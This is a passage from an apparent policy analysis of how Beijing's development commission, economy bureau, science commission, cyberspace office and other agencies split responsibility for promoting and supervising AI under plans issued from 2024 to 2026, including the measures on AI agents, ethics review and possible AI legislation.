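Filing gave the cyberspace office a well-defined job, but the only written guide to most other AI work was still the clause that separates research from industry. In July 2024 the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, the economy bureau and the science commission issued the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), which divided the work task by task. "AI+" is the official phrase for bringing AI into other sectors. The plan set targets of three to five foundation models (large general models that others can adapt), 100 models for particular industries and 1,000 successful uses by the end of 2025.

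### Who got which task in 2024

The plan has seventeen application tasks, each with at least one responsible unit.

| Responsible unit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Economy bureau | Robotics, industrial AI, digital marketing, commercial applications |
| Science commission | AI for research, spatial computing, joint research platforms |
| Cyberspace office and the city police | Content security |
| Self-driving office, economy bureau, transport commission and traffic police | Transport |
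| Other bodies, including the education and health commissions and the high court | Education, healthcare, culture, government services, finance, courts, broadcasting, electricity |

Most of the economy bureau's and science commission's tasks fit the older clause, since commercial applications are a matter of industry and AI for research is a matter of science. The science commission's spatial computing task fits less well. It involves combining map, sensor and location data into a model of the city and testing it in business districts and other public areas. This is closer to city management than to research, and the plan gives no reason for assigning it to the commission.

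Under the content security task, the cyberspace office and the police were to build a platform that uses large models to review text, images, audio and video in bulk. This would make online censorship cheaper and help internet platforms comply with the rules. The task is unrelated to checking whether a company's chatbot is safe.

A separate paragraph on safety covers the supervision of AI companies, and it is the only one of the plan's six supporting measures with no responsible unit. Its tasks are guiding companies to follow the national rules on generative AI, getting the city's models online, writing standards for grading models, and monitoring risks. The cyberspace office was the obvious agency for the first two because it had been handling filings for almost a year by then, but there was no obvious agency for the other two.

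The development commission has none of the seventeen application tasks, but it and the economy bureau are both responsible units for all five other supporting measures, which cover organisation, computing power and data, funding, promotion and talent. The science commission is a responsible unit for all of these except computing power and data, where the Beijing Communications Administration, MIIT's branch in the city, is listed.

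Under the funding measure, the three agencies could support a major application project or a joint research platform with up to 50 million yuan. They could also issue vouchers towards the cost of using models, worth up to 100 million yuan a year across the city.

A company that makes delivery robots for hospitals, for example, would fall under several agencies' assignments. The economy bureau is responsible for robotics, including test sites for robots in healthcare, while the health commission and the medical insurance bureau are responsible for AI in hospitals. Money for a large project would come through the three agencies that share the funding measure. If the company also opened a chatbot to the public, it would have to deal with the cyberspace office. The plan clearly identifies each of these agencies but doesn't say which of them should settle a disagreement about the robot.

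### The coordination mechanism

Such disagreements would presumably go to the "citywide artificial intelligence coordination mechanism", which was to lead the agencies in carrying out the plan. The plan names six of these agencies (the development commission, the economy bureau, the science commission, the education and health commissions, and the Party committee's propaganda department) and then adds "etc." The list covers the agencies carrying out the plan, so it may not match the mechanism's membership. It does not include the cyberspace office, and the plan does not name a chair for the mechanism.

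The mechanism may have grown out of the AI task force that the city wanted to strengthen in 2023, but the 2024 plan doesn't mention the task force.

Lin Jianhua, a deputy director of the development commission, summed up the approach in July 2026 as "one commission, one sector; one district, one product" (一委一业、一区一品), 千龙网 reported. Each department promotes AI in the sector it already runs, and each district picks at least one speciality. A good argument for this approach is that an education department, for example, knows what schools need and already has authority over them. The weakness is that no sector department is responsible for general problems, such as the safety of AI systems used in many sectors.

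### The economy bureau follows MIIT into the factory

The economy bureau's own plans from 2025 onwards put money behind its share of the work. In May 2025, a month after its plan for software companies, it issued one for AI in "new industrialisation" (新型工业化), the national slogan for upgrading manufacturing, with sixteen measures. According to Yuanli Society's *Beijing* (2025), it offered:

- up to 50 million yuan for pilot platforms and flexible production lines for products such as AI phones, AI glasses and robots
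- up to 30 million yuan for demonstration factories that use intelligent robots
- up to 30 million yuan towards the computing costs of leading industry models.

The national opinions on "AI + manufacturing" followed in January 2026. According to the text published by Zhitongcaijing, MIIT and its partners addressed them first to local industry departments, then to cyberspace offices, development commissions and five other kinds of department. Local science departments are not on the list, except as "relevant units". But the opinions rely on national high-tech zones to spread new AI products. In Beijing that zone is Zhongguancun, which the science commission's shared office manages, so a policy aimed mainly at the economy bureau still needs the science commission's help.

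The bureau's industrial internet plan for 2026–2028 applies the same policy to Beijing. Its target of 100 high-quality industrial data sets by 2028 is close to the national opinions' target of data sets for 100 industrial fields by 2027. Either Beijing expects to supply a large part of the national total, or the two targets use different counting methods.

The bureau's target is 100 "high-level" (高水平) industrial agents. Science and Technology Daily reported that by October 2026 developers had already built more than 1,200 agents on Yangmei (杨梅), an industrial platform in the city. The target must therefore mean a selected group, and its difficulty depends on how the bureau selects them.

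### The science commission's research plans

In July 2025 the science commission, the Zhongguancun committee and other agencies issued the city's 2025–2027 plan for AI in scientific research. 千龙网 called it the first local policy in China devoted to the subject. The plan covers five fields, including medicine and new materials.

A second plan appeared within a year. Beijing Municipal Government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) describes eighteen tasks and six priority fields, including high-energy physics, quantum technology and plant and animal breeding. Its main idea is the autonomous laboratory, where AI systems design experiments, machines carry them out and the results feed back into the models. The summary names no issuing agency and doesn't mention the earlier plan, although the two plans overlap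 for two years. The science commission is most likely the agency responsible. Its deputy director, Liu Weihua, told Science and Technology Daily about the city's autonomous laboratories and about an agent that can write a specialist literature review in three hours.

New materials and robotics are as hard to assign to one agency as large models. The commission's (北京市科委) draft plan for AI in new materials, *北京市加快推动“人工智能+新材料”创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）*, covers smart laboratories and shared research data, but its opening sentence also includes a pledge to advance "new industrialisation", the slogan in the title of the economy bureau's May 2025 plan. The 2024 plan assigned robotics to the economy bureau alone, but the title of a later city plan for 2025–2027, listed by 千龙网, includes both "scientific and technological innovation" and "industrial cultivation".

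### The development commission moves to the front

On 5 January 2026 Yang Xiuling, the director of the development commission, announced a new AI plan for the city at a conference (智通財經, 2026). The action plan for building an AI innovation highland (人工智能创新高地), meaning a leading centre, succeeds the city's main AI plan from 2023, which the science commission drafted.

The new plan is also more ambitious about industry. It has nine initiatives and aims for a core AI industry of more than 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026). That is more than double the 450 billion yuan that Yang gave as the industry's expected size for 2025. 王 (2026) writes that the initiatives cover different stages and fields of the AI industry, which helps explain why a department with a view of the whole economy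 led the announcement. However, an announcement is weaker evidence of who does the work, and the press reports do not identify which agency is responsible for each initiative.

The development commission's leading role is clearer in the measures on AI agents that the city issued on 21 July 2026. 千龙网 published the full text, which has ten articles. The development commission comes first among the issuing agencies, followed by the cyberspace office, the science commission with the Zhongguancun committee, and the economy bureau. The science commission and the Zhongguancun committee share an office, and the commission's seal stands in for the committee's.

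The cyberspace office did not help issue the 2024 plan. Its inclusion in 2026 probably reflects a national guideline on agents from that May. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) reports that the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued the guideline together. The Beijing measures cite it under a CAC document number. Three of the four city agencies are local counterparts of the guideline's issuers, and the fourth is the city's science commission. The national guideline lists the CAC, the internet regulator, first, while the Beijing measures put the development commission, which handles economic planning, first.

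Unlike the 2024 plan, the ten articles do not name responsible units. Many are easy to match to an agency by subject. "Intelligent scientists" and autonomous laboratories suit the science commission, and rebuilding industrial software around agents suits the economy bureau. Article 7, on safety, is harder to match. It calls for a system that supervises agents by type and level of risk, regular action against malicious use, and steps against the abuse of market power. Action on market power would normally involve the market regulator, which did not issue the articles.

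Article 10 makes the development commission responsible for coordination, together with the other three and "other departments". Selected projects can now receive up to 100 million yuan from the commission, twice the 2024 limit (张, 2026, *北京推出10条举措加快智能体引领发展*). The economy bureau has its own support for AI agents. Its deputy director, Chen Zhaohui, told Science and Technology Daily that eligible computing, software upgrades and first uses of models could receive up to 30 million yuan.

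### Coordination without an AI bureau

The city's five-year plans for 2026–2030 continue the move away from naming responsible agencies. Two of them cover AI at length: 北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划 (2026), on the digital economy, and 北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划 (2026), on the industrial system. Neither assigns tasks to agencies, and each relies on a different coordinating body.

| Document | Responsible units | Who coordinates |
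|---|---|---|
| "AI+" plan, 2024 | Named for everything except safety | Citywide AI coordination mechanism |
| Measures on AI agents, 2026 | None named | Development commission |
| Digital economy plan, 2026–2030 | None named | Mechanism for making Beijing a global model city for the digital economy |
| Industrial system plan, 2026–2030 | None named; to be decided later | Mechanism for integrating technological innovation with industry |

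Five-year plans are broad documents, and the industrial one expressly leaves it to its mechanism to divide up the tasks and assign responsibility for each. A detailed division may therefore exist in working papers, as the 2021 task sheet did. But a company reading the published plans in 2026 would learn less about which agency does what than it would have from the 2024 plan.

Beijing has kept its existing agencies and strengthened the one that coordinates them. The three documents from 2026 do not create a separate AI bureau. Such a bureau could give companies one point of contact and take charge of matters such as agent safety, but it would have to take powers from the existing agencies or add a layer above them. It would still need the health commission for hospitals and the police for traffic. In October Lin still described the next step as closer coordination between departments, districts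 and companies, Science and Technology Daily reported.

Coordination could itself be fragmented, because the table lists three coordinating mechanisms besides the development commission. Their membership may well overlap, but if it doesn't, an AI project in a factory could come under all of them.

### Where the economy bureau supervises

The economy bureau mostly promotes AI, but it also has some supervisory work. The filing rules generally don't cover an agent that schedules production inside a factory, because it isn't a service to the public. The agent's security still matters, since a fault or an attack could stop the production line or leak the factory's data.

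The bureau's 2026–2028 plan deals with this through the national system for industrial internet security, 路轶晨 reported. A company grades its own systems by risk, protects them to the level each grade requires, has them assessed and corrects any faults. The plan extends similar grading to industrial data. The bureau also wants AI agents to have digital identities, so that a factory can check which agent is acting and trace what it did.

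The bureau's network security management centre does part of the daily work. According to its 2026 budget paper, the centre monitors threats to networks and data in the city's industry and information sector, reports risks and helps with emergencies. The paper calls this work "technical and auxiliary", which suggests that the bureau itself keeps the power to give companies orders. The centre plans to spend 237 million yuan in 2026, but it also runs the government's own wired and wireless networks, so that figure is a poor measure of spending on supervision.

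Plans for registering agents could cause confusion. The economy bureau wants to explore a network in which industrial agents have a common identity and register what they can do. In their January opinions, MIIT and its partners also proposed a system for registering and identifying agents. Both are separate from the cyberspace office's registration of public applications built on filed models. A company that sells one agent to factories and to the public could eventually have to register it under one of these plans and also with the cyberspace office, unless the agencies connect their systems.

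The 2024 plan made the bureau one of four units responsible for AI in transport, along with the self-driving office, the transport commission and the traffic police. Their tasks included training self-driving systems in simulation and using data from vehicles and roads to predict congestion. These are development tasks, so the bureau's inclusion does not show that it can approve vehicles for the road.

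Under the digital economy plan, the area where connected vehicles and smart road equipment work together is to grow from 600 square kilometres in 2025 to 2,260 by 2030. The work is part of a national trial run jointly by MIIT and the housing ministry, so it gives the economy bureau another link to MIIT. MIIT's role goes beyond promotion for vehicles too, since the January opinions call for safety assessments of vehicles with self-driving functions before they enter the market.

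### Ethics review

Ethics review is the least settled part of the division. In the January opinions, MIIT and its partners called for carrying out the national measures on managing AI ethics, strengthening industry self-discipline and helping companies prevent ethical risks. The text in Zhitongcaijing gives local departments no procedure or deadline for this and does not specify which of the eight kinds of department should check a company's review.

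In one sentence of its digital economy plan, the city promises to strengthen both ethics review and generative AI filing. The plan doesn't give ethics review a known office, procedure or public list, all of which filing has. The economy bureau has a claim to the work because MIIT is promoting the national measures, and the science commission has one because many of the questions arise during research. For now, a Beijing company can't tell from these plans which of the two to ask about ethics review.

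### A national AI law

Legislation could settle some of these questions. The State Council's 2026 legislative work plan called for faster progress on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. It also covered legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, cybersecurity, supply-chain security and important uses of AI. This list does not show whether the CAC, MIIT or another body would lead, or whether the result would be one general law or several narrower ones.

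A law that gave the CAC general authority over AI would extend the work of Beijing's cyberspace office beyond services offered to the public. If each ministry kept its own field, the city's economy bureau would have a firmer basis for supervising AI in factories, and the present division of responsibility would probably survive.

Beijing's July measures also call for faster work on a local law for the AI industry, and its digital economy plan includes local legislation on AI. An earlier local law, the city's digital economy regulation, put the economy bureau in charge of promoting the digital economy. Neither the July measures nor the plan names an agency to do the same for AI.
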